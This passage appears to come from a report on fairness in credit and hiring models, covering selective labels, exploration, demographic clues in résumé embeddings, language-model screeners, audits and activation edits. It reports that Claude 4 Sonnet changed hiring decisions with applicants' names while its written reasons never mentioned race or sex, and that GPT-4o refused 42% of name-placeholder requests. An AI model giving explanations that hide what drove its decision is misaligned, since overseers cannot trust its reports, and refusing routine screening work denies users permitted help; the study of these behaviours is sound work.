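Kallus and Zhou propose weighting the approved people so that they resemble all applicants. This requires the refused applicants' files but not their outcomes. In the example, each of the 10 approved people with weak files in group B would count four times, and the model's rate for the group would correctly be 60%. But if the old lender had refused all 40 such applicants, there would be nobody to weight. The weights would also be wrong if the lender had chosen those 10 for an unrecorded reason related to repayment.

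Predicting the missing outcomes can create false gaps of its own. Valdrighi and colleagues derive a formula for the gap between groups in the share who would repay. With r for the share of a group that the lender refuses, and e for the average error of its predictions about those people,

apparent gap = true gap + (r × e in group B) − (r × e in group A)

Suppose 70% of each group would repay, and the lender refuses 30% of group A and 60% of group B. If its predictions for refused people are 10 points too low in both groups, it will estimate that 67% of group A and 64% of group B would repay. The estimate for group B is lower because the error applies to twice as large a share of that group.

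### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Some decision-makers approve people whom stricter ones would reject, so some of the missing outcomes can be learned without making new loans. Kallus and Zhou describe earlier work by Lakkaraju and colleagues, who used differences in strictness between judges to study decisions about pretrial release.

The same idea works for loan officers. Suppose the 1,000 applications are split at random between two officers, 500 each. The strict one approves 250, of whom 15 default. The lenient one approves 350, of whom 45 default. If the lenient officer had approved all 500, between 45 and 195 would have defaulted, because the outcomes of the 150 rejected applicants are unknown. Those 500 are a random sample of all applicants, so the range for the overall default rate narrows from 6–46% to 9–39%, ignoring chance differences between the samples.

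The lenient officer's 100 extra approvals brought 30 extra defaults. If the lenient officer would also approve everyone the strict one approves, then about 30% of the people on whom they disagree would default.

This method costs nothing, but it works only if applications reach the officers at random, and the bank learns nothing about people whom both would refuse. A lender that applies one automatic cutoff to everybody can't use it, but may still be able to see how refused applicants handled other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did. That leaves out people whom every lender turned down.

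### Reporting a range

A lender that can't find the missing outcomes can at least report the range of results those outcomes could produce. The range also matters legally, because accuracy figures that cover only the selected people can mislead about whether a system complies with the law. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) points out that American employment law can require an employer to replace a selection procedure if a less discriminatory one would serve its purposes, and that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate.

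The drawback of reporting ranges is that they often overlap, which can leave two models unranked. Mansouri tested this on loans with known outcomes by hiding about 55% of the outcomes, in a way that depended on whether the borrower had repaid. When the ranges allowed for the right amount of hidden difference, they ranked 37 of 60 pairs of models correctly and left 23 undecided. Assuming no hidden difference produced a ranking for every pair, but 16 of 120 rankings were wrong.

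Bücker's results for the German bank were less encouraging. Nine characteristics or categories seemed to predict repayment among accepted existing customers. Bücker allowed for the possibility that applicants who would repay were up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as applicants with the same file who would not. Under that assumption, only one of the nine, the worst credit bureau class, still had a clear direction of effect at 95% confidence.

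Even so, a range is sometimes enough to act on. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of correct decisions and fairness by how similar the groups' selection rates are. They can construct a replacement for some existing algorithms that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

### Lending and hiring in order to learn

The most direct remedy is to approve some people whom the model would refuse, which researchers call exploration. Suppose the lender gives loans to 40 of its 400 refused applicants, chosen at random, and 12 default. It can then estimate that 30% of refused applicants would default, plus or minus about 14 points. The range for the default rate among all 1,000 applicants narrows from 6–46% to about 12–24%.

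If each default costs the lender $5,000 and each repaid loan earns it $1,000, the experiment costs a net $32,000. It also leaves 12 people with a default on their record. But 28 people repay loans they would otherwise have been denied.

Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, suggest ways to limit the cost. In their model, a lender approves some applicants it would normally reject, but none below a minimum score. They prove that this removes bias from the lender's estimates when the score distributions have a single peak, so the lender's conclusions about people below the minimum still rest partly on that assumption. They also suggest cheaper trials, such as a small loan before a large one, or an internship before a permanent job. These give noisier information, because someone may repay a small loan on time and default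 on a large one, and in their model the bias fades more slowly.

Employers can use some of their interviews to learn about applicants from unfamiliar backgrounds. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a résumé-screening algorithm that adds a bonus to an applicant's predicted quality when the firm knows little about similar applicants. Suppose a firm has interviewed 200 applicants from a familiar background and hired 30% of them, and has interviewed four from an unusual background and hired one, or 25%. With a bonus of one standard error, applicants from the familiar background score 33% and those from the unusual background score 47%, so the firm interviews someone from the unusual background. The bonus shrinks as the firm gathers more data, so if those interviews keep going badly, the firm stops choosing applicants from that background.

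According to HR Dive, a trade publication, the bonus can come from an unusual college major, location or work history, so it doesn't have to depend on race or sex. The woman with the fourteen-month gap might get one if few earlier applicants had a similar history.

Using recruiting data from a Fortune 500 firm, Li and colleagues found that their algorithm would select a more diverse set of applicants than the firm's own process did, and that more of those it selected would be hired. Hiring reflects the firm's later judgment, so this doesn't show that these applicants would do the job better. The researchers also simulated changes in applicant quality over time and report that algorithms with exploration learned about these changes more effectively.

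Exploration collects missing labels but can't supply missing inputs. If the bank lends to 40 newcomers who each have one clean loan on file, it will learn that about 16% of them default, as it had already estimated. It still won't know in advance which ones are reliable. But each newcomer who repays will then have two clean loans on file, which lowers her estimated risk on the next loan to 14%.

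## Traces of group membership that remain in an application

Unlike a credit file, a job application is mostly prose, which a program must turn into numbers before a model can use it. A model can often work out an applicant's sex or ethnicity from those numbers, even after someone has deleted the name.

### How text becomes numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) describes a simple way to make one for a résumé. A program called Word2Vec gives each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. The résumé's embedding is the average of the lists for its skills, job titles and other relevant words. Suppose each list has only two numbers, (0.9, 0.1) for "Python" and (0.1, 0.7) for "accounting". A résumé containing just those two words has the embedding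 (0.5, 0.4).

Newer embedding models process whole passages, so word order and style also affect the hundreds or thousands of numbers they return. A developer can train a hiring model on these numbers like any other inputs. But information about an applicant's experience and sex is spread across many of them, so the developer can't remove the information about sex by deleting a single column.

### What remains after the names are gone

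Parasurama and Sedoc had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, along with each applicant's sex. They paired men and women who had similar experience, degrees and skills, then trained models to distinguish the men's résumés from the women's.

They measured success by AUC ("area under the curve"), the usual name for the share of pairs ranked correctly in the credit studies. Here it is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing gives 50%.

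| Removed from the résumés | AUC for sex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% |
| Names, email addresses and links | 78% |
| Also words such as "waitress" | 75% |
| Also hobbies | 75% |
| The same, with a more powerful model | 82% |
| Also the 5,000 most revealing terms | 76% |
| Also the 20,000 most revealing terms | 64% |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing terms | 54% |

The first four rows come from a model that only counts words. The more powerful model also uses context, and it recovered most of the information that the deletions had hidden. Words that revealed applicants' gender included "forklift" and "sergeant" for men, and "ballet" and "receptionist" for women.

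Deleting enough terms from a résumé hides the applicant's sex, but it eventually removes the qualifications too. Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a screening model to predict who got a callback. As terms were deleted, its performance held up until the AUC for detecting sex fell to about 70%, and then got worse. That 70% may understate how detectable sex still was, because they tested the shortened résumés with a model trained on fuller ones. A model trained on the shortened versions might have found other clues.

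AI writing tools can add clues to group membership that the applicant never supplied. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles, pairing each profile with 40 names. They then removed the names and merged gendered job titles, so that *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* (a male and a female specialist) became one form. A simple word-counting model could still identify which résumés had been written under women's names, with an AUC of 90% for ChatGPT's résumés and 92% for Gemini's. The main clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the tools used more often for women. The résumés showed almost no trace of whether the name was German or Turkish.

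The profiles were the same for every name, so this clue cannot reflect any difference in ability. An applicant can probably avoid it by leaving her name out of the prompt.

### An experiment with a known bias

Clues like these do the most damage when the labels are biased, because a model can use them to give lower scores to the group the labels disfavor. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 real applications to a large master's program in public policy. Each application contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and several short essays. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20, with most between 10 and 17.

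The researchers treated these scores as the true scores, then biased them by raising each man's score by a random amount that averaged b points and lowering each woman's in the same way. They varied b from 0 to 2.5. When b was 2.5, a man scored on average 5 points more than a woman with the same true score.

They then embedded the documents and trained a linear formula to predict the damaged scores from about 1,000 numbers per applicant, none of which recorded sex. They "admitted" the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions. As b grew, the share of women in the admitted class fell almost to zero. The class also got worse by the officers' original scores, because weaker men displaced stronger women.

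Leaving out sex made little difference because the embeddings revealed it with an AUC of 99.6%. Write p for the probability that an applicant is a man, given the embedding. The damage adds b points with probability p and subtracts b points with probability 1 − p, so the best prediction of the damaged score is

prediction of the true score + b × (2p − 1)

If the embedding contained no information about sex, p would be the same for everyone, so the second term could not change the ranking. Here p was close to 0 or 1 for most applicants, so nearly all of the bias remained in the ranking.

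Isley and colleagues checked this with an audit that compared a model's predictions for male and female versions of the same application. They used language models to write both versions, changing names, pronouns, titles and memberships such as fraternities. Switching from the female to the male version raised p by 0.91 on average. With b at 1, that increase would by itself give the male version an advantage of 2 × 0.91, or about 1.8 points. The actual advantage was about 1.2 points because a model trained on the undamaged scores favored the female versions by 0.64 points.

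### Redaction, orthogonalization and marginalization

Isley and colleagues redacted signs of sex from the text before embedding it, replacing names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they". The AUC for predicting sex fell from 99.6% to 81.3%, so a good deal of the bias could remain.

An audit that compares male and female versions of an application would miss this, because redaction makes the two versions identical and the model must give them the same score. Suppose b is 1, p is 30%, and a woman's redacted file still looks like a woman's. Her prediction is 0.4 points too low, and so is the prediction for a man whose file looks the same. Changing either applicant's name makes no difference. But more women than men have files like that, so women as a group are still at a disadvantage.

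Orthogonalization changes the embedding rather than the text. Isley and colleagues adjusted the embedding's numbers so that none of them was correlated with sex. The ideal version makes the whole embedding independent of sex, like the encoder in "Inputs that do not reveal the group", and has the same side effect of demographic parity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 40 places, and 30 of the best 40 applicants are women. A model whose inputs are independent of sex will admit about 20 of each, so roughly 10 or more of those 30 women will be rejected. In the experiment, orthogonalization admitted a class with lower true scores than the researchers' own method did, and the audit still found a moderate bias. Isley and colleagues add that orthogonalization might count as illegal balancing by sex.

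A related method finds the direction that separates male from female words in an embedding and removes it. When Parasurama and Sedoc used word embeddings treated this way, the AUC for predicting sex fell from 68% to 67%.

Marginalization scores the male and the female version of each application and takes a weighted average, much as Tenev did with ethnicity in the mortgage data. An audit of a marginalized model finds no bias, because the average is the same whichever version the model receives. In Isley and colleagues' tests, marginalization generally did better than redaction and orthogonalization, but it admitted far fewer women and a less well-prepared class than their own method did.

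The original model favored women by 0.64 points, and marginalization cancels that advantage along with the damage. Canceling the advantage would be right if the officers had been favoring women, but apparently they hadn't. Among applicants with similar qualifications, men scored 0.17 points higher than women, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### How fair labels can produce a biased model

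Isley and colleagues show why a model trained on fair officers' scores can still be unfair. Suppose officers add 2 points for anyone who has done public service, and 60% of the women and 30% of the men have done some. If the embedding misses public service but reveals sex, the best prediction adds 1.2 points for every woman and 0.6 for every man.

Changing a man's name to a woman's raises his predicted score by 0.6 points, even though every training label was fair. The model has no data on whether applicants have done public service, so it uses sex as a proxy. As a result, a man who has done public service gets 1.4 points too few, and a woman who hasn't gets 1.2 too many.

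For linear models, the researchers prove a general formula:

audit bias = s₁ × w₁ + s₂ × w₂ + …

Each s is the average change in one input when the application switches from female to male, and each w is the model's weight on that input. Even with perfect labels, the sum differs from zero whenever the inputs that change with sex also help, on balance, to predict the score, as they often will if relevant information is missing.

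This may explain the 0.64 points, though the evidence is not strong. The estimate has a margin of error of 0.56, so the true figure could be close to zero. But a model with a wider set of inputs, including facts about past academic performance that the embeddings captured poorly, showed virtually no bias when trained on the true scores. We would expect this if missing facts were the cause.

Debiasing the labels would not help in such a case, because nothing is wrong with them. The developer has to find the missing fact and add it to the inputs.

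### Amazon's résumé model

The same ambiguity affects Amazon's recruiting tool, a well-known failure in automated hiring. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, described the project for Reuters based on interviews with five people who knew about it. The team, which began work in 2014, built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. It trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from ten years of past résumés, most of which came from men.

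By 2015 Amazon had realized that its résumé-rating tool was not gender-neutral for technical jobs. The models gave lower ratings to résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. They gave higher ratings to résumés with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to particular terms, but had no guarantee that other terms wouldn't have the same effect. It disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

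Most accounts blame Amazon's past hiring for its automated hiring tool's discrimination against women. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

Isley and colleagues offer the missing-fact explanation as an alternative. Suppose that experience with one specialized system mattered for a job, that more of the male applicants had it, and that the 50,000 terms didn't capture it. A model could then have marked down the word "women's" as a sign that the experience was lacking, even if Amazon had judged every past applicant fairly. A woman who had the experience would have been at a disadvantage under either explanation.

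Amazon needed better labels if prejudice had distorted the old decisions, and better inputs if the terms left out something relevant. Dastin does not report what label the models predicted, so the public evidence does not show which explanation is right, and both may be. Dastin's sources did say that the models often recommended unqualified people and that the results were almost random, which suggests that the models lacked relevant information. A model that measured ability well but had learned from prejudiced managers' decisions should at least have found capable men.

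### Starting from a list of criteria

All three methods that Isley and colleagues tested try to remove sex from the full contents of an application. Their own remedy instead includes only the information that matters to the decision. They worked with the admissions staff to write 396 criteria, based at first on the officers' scoring guide. Of these, 335 came from transcripts, such as grades in calculus and microeconomics, 39 from letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. A language model read each document and filled in the values, and the researchers trained their formula on these values instead of the embeddings. They call the result a rubric embedding.

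The criteria predicted an applicant's sex only weakly, with an AUC of 61.7%. Switching an applicant's sex hardly changed the predictions, however large b was. At every level of b, this method produced the admitted class with the highest true scores and the most even balance of men and women. It was also competitive on grades and test scores, though not the best on every measure.

The criteria predicted the true scores better than the embeddings did, but predicted the damaged scores less well. Adding the embeddings to the criteria also made predictions of the true scores worse, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' proof about extra inputs and biased labels would suggest. A developer who could test only against the damaged scores would therefore have chosen the wrong model.

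The pattern was much the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with other kinds of model, with a different embedding program, and with a bias by race instead of sex.

The experiment does favor the criteria in one respect. It treats the officers' scores as the truth, and the criteria came from the officers' own guide. The researchers even looked for missing criteria when an early model's scores differed greatly from the officers'. Unsurprisingly, the criteria recover the officers' scores better than a general-purpose embedding does. If the officers undervalue something, scores based on these criteria probably will too.

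To address this, the researchers ran another test, using first-year grades in quantitative courses as the ground truth. The criteria again did better than the embeddings. This is reassuring because admissions officers don't assign those grades, but the grades exist only for students who enrolled.

The method also protects against some biases much better than others. In the main experiment the bias depended only on sex, and a list of criteria that hides sex blocks most of it. The researchers also simulated officers who favored economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men. Switching an applicant's sex still made almost no difference, and the model using the criteria still admitted more women than the one using embeddings. But as the advantage given to those majors grew, the admitted class got worse, and eventually it was worse than the class selected using embeddings. A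 student's major was on the list, so the model could learn to give it too much weight.

If an employer's managers have always marked down people with gaps in their careers, and "unbroken employment" is one of the criteria, a model trained on their decisions will learn to penalize a woman who spent fourteen months nursing her father. Removing that criterion would spare her this penalty, but no criterion could record the reason for the gap, because her file doesn't mention it.

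Isley and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Writing the list took a lot of time and expert knowledge. The method relies on the language model to fill in the values consistently, but a few values shifted when the applicant's sex changed. The method also rules out using group membership where that might be justified, as in some medical decisions, and they have tried it at only one master's program.

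### Language models as screeners

An employer can also use a language model to judge applications without training it on the employer's own records. Correcting those records then does not change the model's judgments. Any association it makes between a hobby and being a good employee comes from other data.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models in this role. They wrote 100 résumés without names for real job ads in Singapore and made 40 versions of each. The versions had the same qualifications, but each had an added section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that was meant to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, one version mentioned Mandarin and building computers, and another mentioned Tamil and classical Indian dance.

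The models identified ethnicity and sex almost perfectly. They could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and they inferred sex mostly from activities and hobbies. When 32 professionals in Singapore saw the full résumés, they did about as well as the models.

The additions also affected the decisions. In one test, each model compared an expanded résumé with the original and could declare a tie. In the other, it scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group achieved the top score for a job. In both tests, the gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. Chinese men did best overall, and Malay and Indian applicants tended to do worst. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably help. (Instructions not to discriminate come under "Language models whose hiring decisions change when job context is added".)

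Some activities might be relevant to a job, so Tan and colleagues ran a further test on four models, using versions of an application that differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version won most often with all four models. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. None of the job ads asked for a particular language, but languages may still have been relevant. About three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, and Mandarin could well help a waiter or an account manager there.

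The additions were deliberately stereotyped, and the researchers present the results as a stress test, not an estimate of real discrimination. A follow-up, *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), suggests that the effect may be much smaller elsewhere. It tested nine smaller models on 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. The models still identified the intended background 76% of the time, and always when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

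Yet the models hardly acted on what they could infer. Their scores for minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. When Chen and Xiao made the models choose between two résumés, one group's selection rate appeared to be only 39% of another's, which would fall far below the four-fifths rule's threshold. But the models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent bias disappeared.

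That criticism does not apply directly to the Singapore study, which allowed ties. The two studies also used different models, places and clues, so they could both be right. The effect of a small difference in scores depends on how the employer uses the scores. If everyone above 70 gets an interview, a tenth of a point will rarely change who gets one. In the Singapore scoring test, only the top score counted, and groups reached it for an average of 30% of the jobs, although every résumé for a job showed the same qualifications.

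## Language models whose hiring decisions change when job context is added

A paired-résumé test measures whether a name changes a hiring decision. The tester makes two copies of an application, puts a different name on each, and compares the responses. Economists first used the method on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the best-known case, a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which invented résumés with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than the same résumés with typically Black names.

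Only the pairs with different answers affect the result. When Gao and colleagues gave 24,024 pairs to GPT-3.5, a 2023 model from OpenAI, it approved only the White-named copy in 953 pairs and only the Black-named copy in 443. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

in favor of White names. In the other 94% of pairs, the name made no difference.

### Company details and strict selection

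*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether instructions against bias still work when a prompt looks more like a real employer's. Karvonen and Marks gave each of 111 real IT workers' résumés names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. A language model read one résumé at a time and decided whether to offer an interview. Each prompt also contained one of four instructions, ranging from a one-line reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about equal opportunity.

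In simple prompts the instructions seemed to work, and racial gaps were about 2 points or less. Adding the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page raised Mistral Small's gap from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

Asking the models to give a short reason before deciding removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for some single instructions. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black over White candidates and women over men, though the gaps by sex were generally smaller.

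Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible. They deleted it, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

The models' written reasons did not help reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her military IT experience would transfer to a technology company, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because he had not worked at a technology company.

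Part of the increase may come from the lower acceptance rates. In the simple tests, the four open models (models that anyone can download) accepted 86–95% of applicants. A small advantage changes the decision only for applicants near the cutoff, and few are near it when nearly everyone gets an interview. Suppose a model's underlying scores follow a bell curve and a favored name adds a fifth of a standard deviation. The gap in acceptance rates will be about 2 percentage points if the model accepts 95% of applicants, and almost 8 points if it accepts 40%.

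Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%. On the same assumption, that drop would widen a 2-point gap to less than 4 points. The gap actually rose to 11, so most of the increase must have another cause. Still, testing a model when it accepts most candidates can miss a preference that would appear if the employer were more selective.

### Instructions not to discriminate

Telling a model to ignore gender can fail even without a long company description. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them from 1 to 10 for jobs at invented Japanese companies. The same résumé scored 0.16 points higher on average under a woman's name. When the models were told to disregard name and gender, the gap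 was 0.14 points, and the reduction was small enough to be due to chance.

This seems to conflict with Karvonen and Marks's simple tests, but such a small difference in scores would rarely change a yes-or-no decision.

Deleting the names removed the gap in the Japanese study because nothing else differed between the copies. Real applications usually contain other clues (see "Traces of group membership that remain in an application"). GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

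Smaller models can react to instructions in stranger ways. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It accepted 64% of invented job applicants. When they added "Do not discriminate", it accepted 44%, and their measure of inequality between races more than doubled. When they wrote that it was "very important" for race to have no influence, the model rejected everybody, which closed the gap but made its decisions useless to an employer.

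### Why a test covers only the situations its authors wrote down

In a simple hiring formula, each input has a fixed weight, so one test can reveal what a change in that input does for everybody. In a language model, the effect of a name can depend on everything else in the prompt. A test estimates the gap in the situations it includes, and the gap may be quite different elsewhere. With ten job ads, four instructions, two answer formats and three levels of selectivity, there are already 240 situations. Each new ad adds 24. (Changes in the applicants themselves come under "Corrected models in use: new applicants, later years and feedback".)

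Karvonen and Marks's simple test was right about simple prompts, but its result is not a property of the model itself. An employer would learn more by testing the exact prompt it plans to use, at the acceptance rate it plans to have, and repeating the test whenever either changes.

It would be better still to predict from a model's internal workings which instructions will fail. Karvonen and Marks found a suggestive pattern there, but they had few models to compare and couldn't predict failures consistently.

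Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, give another reason to examine what happens inside a model. They ran a modified version of the same hiring task on three small open models and found no significant gap in hiring rates, but an internal measure of the applicant's perceived expertise still varied with race and sex. Artificially lowering that measure in one model reduced the share of applicants hired from 78% to 53%, which shows that it can affect decisions. Equal hiring rates in one test therefore don't rule out the possibility that an ordinary prompt could turn the hidden difference into a gap in hiring, though the study doesn't prove that one would.

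### Audits that disagree about who benefits

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Their prompt gave the employer's name, the job title and the location, but did not describe the employer's culture or tell the models to avoid bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, among other tasks.

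| Study | What the model produced | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview decision | Black candidates, by up to 12 points, and women |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Callback decision | White candidates, by 2.1 points, and men, by 1.9 |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Callback decision | Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, and women, by up to 5.8; some models showed no clear gap |
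| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Score from 1 to 10 | Women, by 0.16 points |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Men, by 1.0–2.8% |

The first four rows show mostly the same pattern. When recent models decide on interviews or score applicants, they tend to favor women over men and, where the researchers tested race, Black candidates over White ones. The gaps Gao and colleagues found are much smaller than the largest ones in Karvonen and Marks's tests, perhaps because Gao and colleagues' prompt didn't describe a company culture or demand the top 10% of candidates.

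The pattern doesn't extend to every group or place. In the Singapore study by Tan and colleagues, Malay and Indian women did worse than Chinese and White men. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) calls the evidence for India thin and mixed; in one study, models shortlisted applicants from dominant castes more often.

Gao and colleagues found that the direction of bias differs between GPT-3.5 and its successors. They interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 was the only 2023 model they tested. Hoffstedde and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, JobFair, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in health care, finance and construction. If both results are right, the task and wording can also reverse the direction of bias, even for models with the same name. OpenAI's later models fit the idea of a changing bias. GPT-4o-mini favored Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini,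 from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven older models separate questions about hiring, qualifications and pay, using the same 120 résumés. Across the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired and generally got higher ratings for their qualifications, yet five of the seven models offered them less money. An employer that used one of these models for both steps could favor women in hiring and men in pay.

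Wording also explains much of the salary gap. Keita and colleagues used phrases such as "technical lead" in the male versions and "people manager" in the female versions. They tested the effects of name and wording separately with 300 résumés and four models. With the wording held fixed and the model acting as an ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate by 1.2–1.5% in three models and had no clear effect in the fourth. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all four models when the name was held fixed. Some of those phrases could be relevant to pay, so the part of the gap due to wording is not clearly a bias.

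They also had the models play a senior expert with fairness training. This narrowed the gap in some cases and widened it in others.

### Race and sex improved, age and disability did not

The change of direction is most likely due to post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares models before and after this stage. Before it, neither qualifications nor names and other group labels had much effect. Afterward, qualifications had a far larger effect, and the advantages of women and Black candidates were about five times as large.

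| Candidates | Human employers, positive responses | Post-trained models, selection |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black, compared with White | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The human figures come from earlier field experiments. By this comparison, disabled applicants would fare much better with a model than with a typical recruiter, but they would still be at a disadvantage.

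Post-training more than doubled the models' penalty for disability. In the one model family with public training data, fewer safety examples covered the treatment of disabled people than the treatment of women or Black people. That fits the results but doesn't prove that the examples caused them.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten recent open models choose between two applicants at a time. After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely than before to call back applicants over 45, relative to those under 35. They also agreed with one another much more. The share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and reached 21.7% for some combinations of race, sex and age. If the ten models had each rejected half of the applicants independently, all ten would have rejected only about 0.1% of them.

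Some of this agreement between models is a good sign, since better models should identify the same strong candidates. But human employers differ in their prejudices, so a person whom one firm rejects unfairly can try another. Trying another firm is less likely to help if most firms use models with the same tendencies.

### Editing the model's representation of race and sex

Karvonen and Marks propose changing the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. A language model turns each word or part of a word it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises in a series of layers. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in these lists. Moving the numbers one way along the direction strengthens the concept, and moving them the other way weakens or reverses it.

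The edit for race has four steps, which the researchers carry out separately at every layer:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about Black and White people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it usually varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
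4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every list of activations, v, to that midpoint.

The last step uses the formula

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

where v · u, the position of v along u, is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and b is 2. The White-named copy of a résumé produces the activations (3.0, 1.5), which lie at 3 along u. The Black-named copy produces (1.8, −0.1), which lie at 1. The formula moves both to 2 along u, where they become (2.4, 0.7). The rest of the model then processes the two copies identically. In a real model, traces of race can survive in other directions, so the match is not perfect.

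The researchers did the same for sex. On the four open models, the edits brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The edits also worked when the clue to race was membership in an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction.

As a side effect, the edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by half a point or less for two models but by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. Gemma's acceptance rate in the realistic hiring tests also rose from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain a 13.5-point rise. Closing even a 12-point gap by raising the lower group's rate to match the higher one would add only 6 points to the average. The edit apparently made Gemma more lenient toward everyone.

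Nguyen and Tan had less success carrying an edit over to new prompts. They searched for the part of a small Gemma model's activations that represented race and replaced each applicant's values there with an average over applicants of all races. This cut their measure of inequality by 57% in college admissions and 38% in hiring. An edit they developed for admissions also worked in hiring.

But when they presented the same admissions facts as a bulleted list, the edited model accepted fewer than 4% of applicants, down from 41%. The measure of inequality also fell, because so few people got in. The edit also failed to beat a crude baseline when the prompt stated the applicant's race. Edits to a small Llama model transferred even less well.

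The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Nguyen and Tan edited 500 dimensions at one point in a small model. Karvonen and Marks edited one direction each for race and sex, at every word and layer, in models about four to fourteen times as large. Their method carried over from invented scenarios to real résumés and several company descriptions, which is encouraging, but they didn't test it in other situations. An employer that rents a closed model, such as GPT-4o, can't make these edits because it has no access to the model's activations.

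### What equal treatment of matched résumés leaves open

A model that chose applicants by coin toss would pass any paired-résumé test with enough pairs. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports a less extreme version of this problem in an audit of eight AI platforms, where several that looked relatively unbiased couldn't distinguish relevant job experience from irrelevant experience. An employer should also check that the model chooses a qualified applicant over an unqualified one and doesn't favor résumés stuffed with keywords. Even these checks don't show how well the chosen people would perform, because the applicants are invented.

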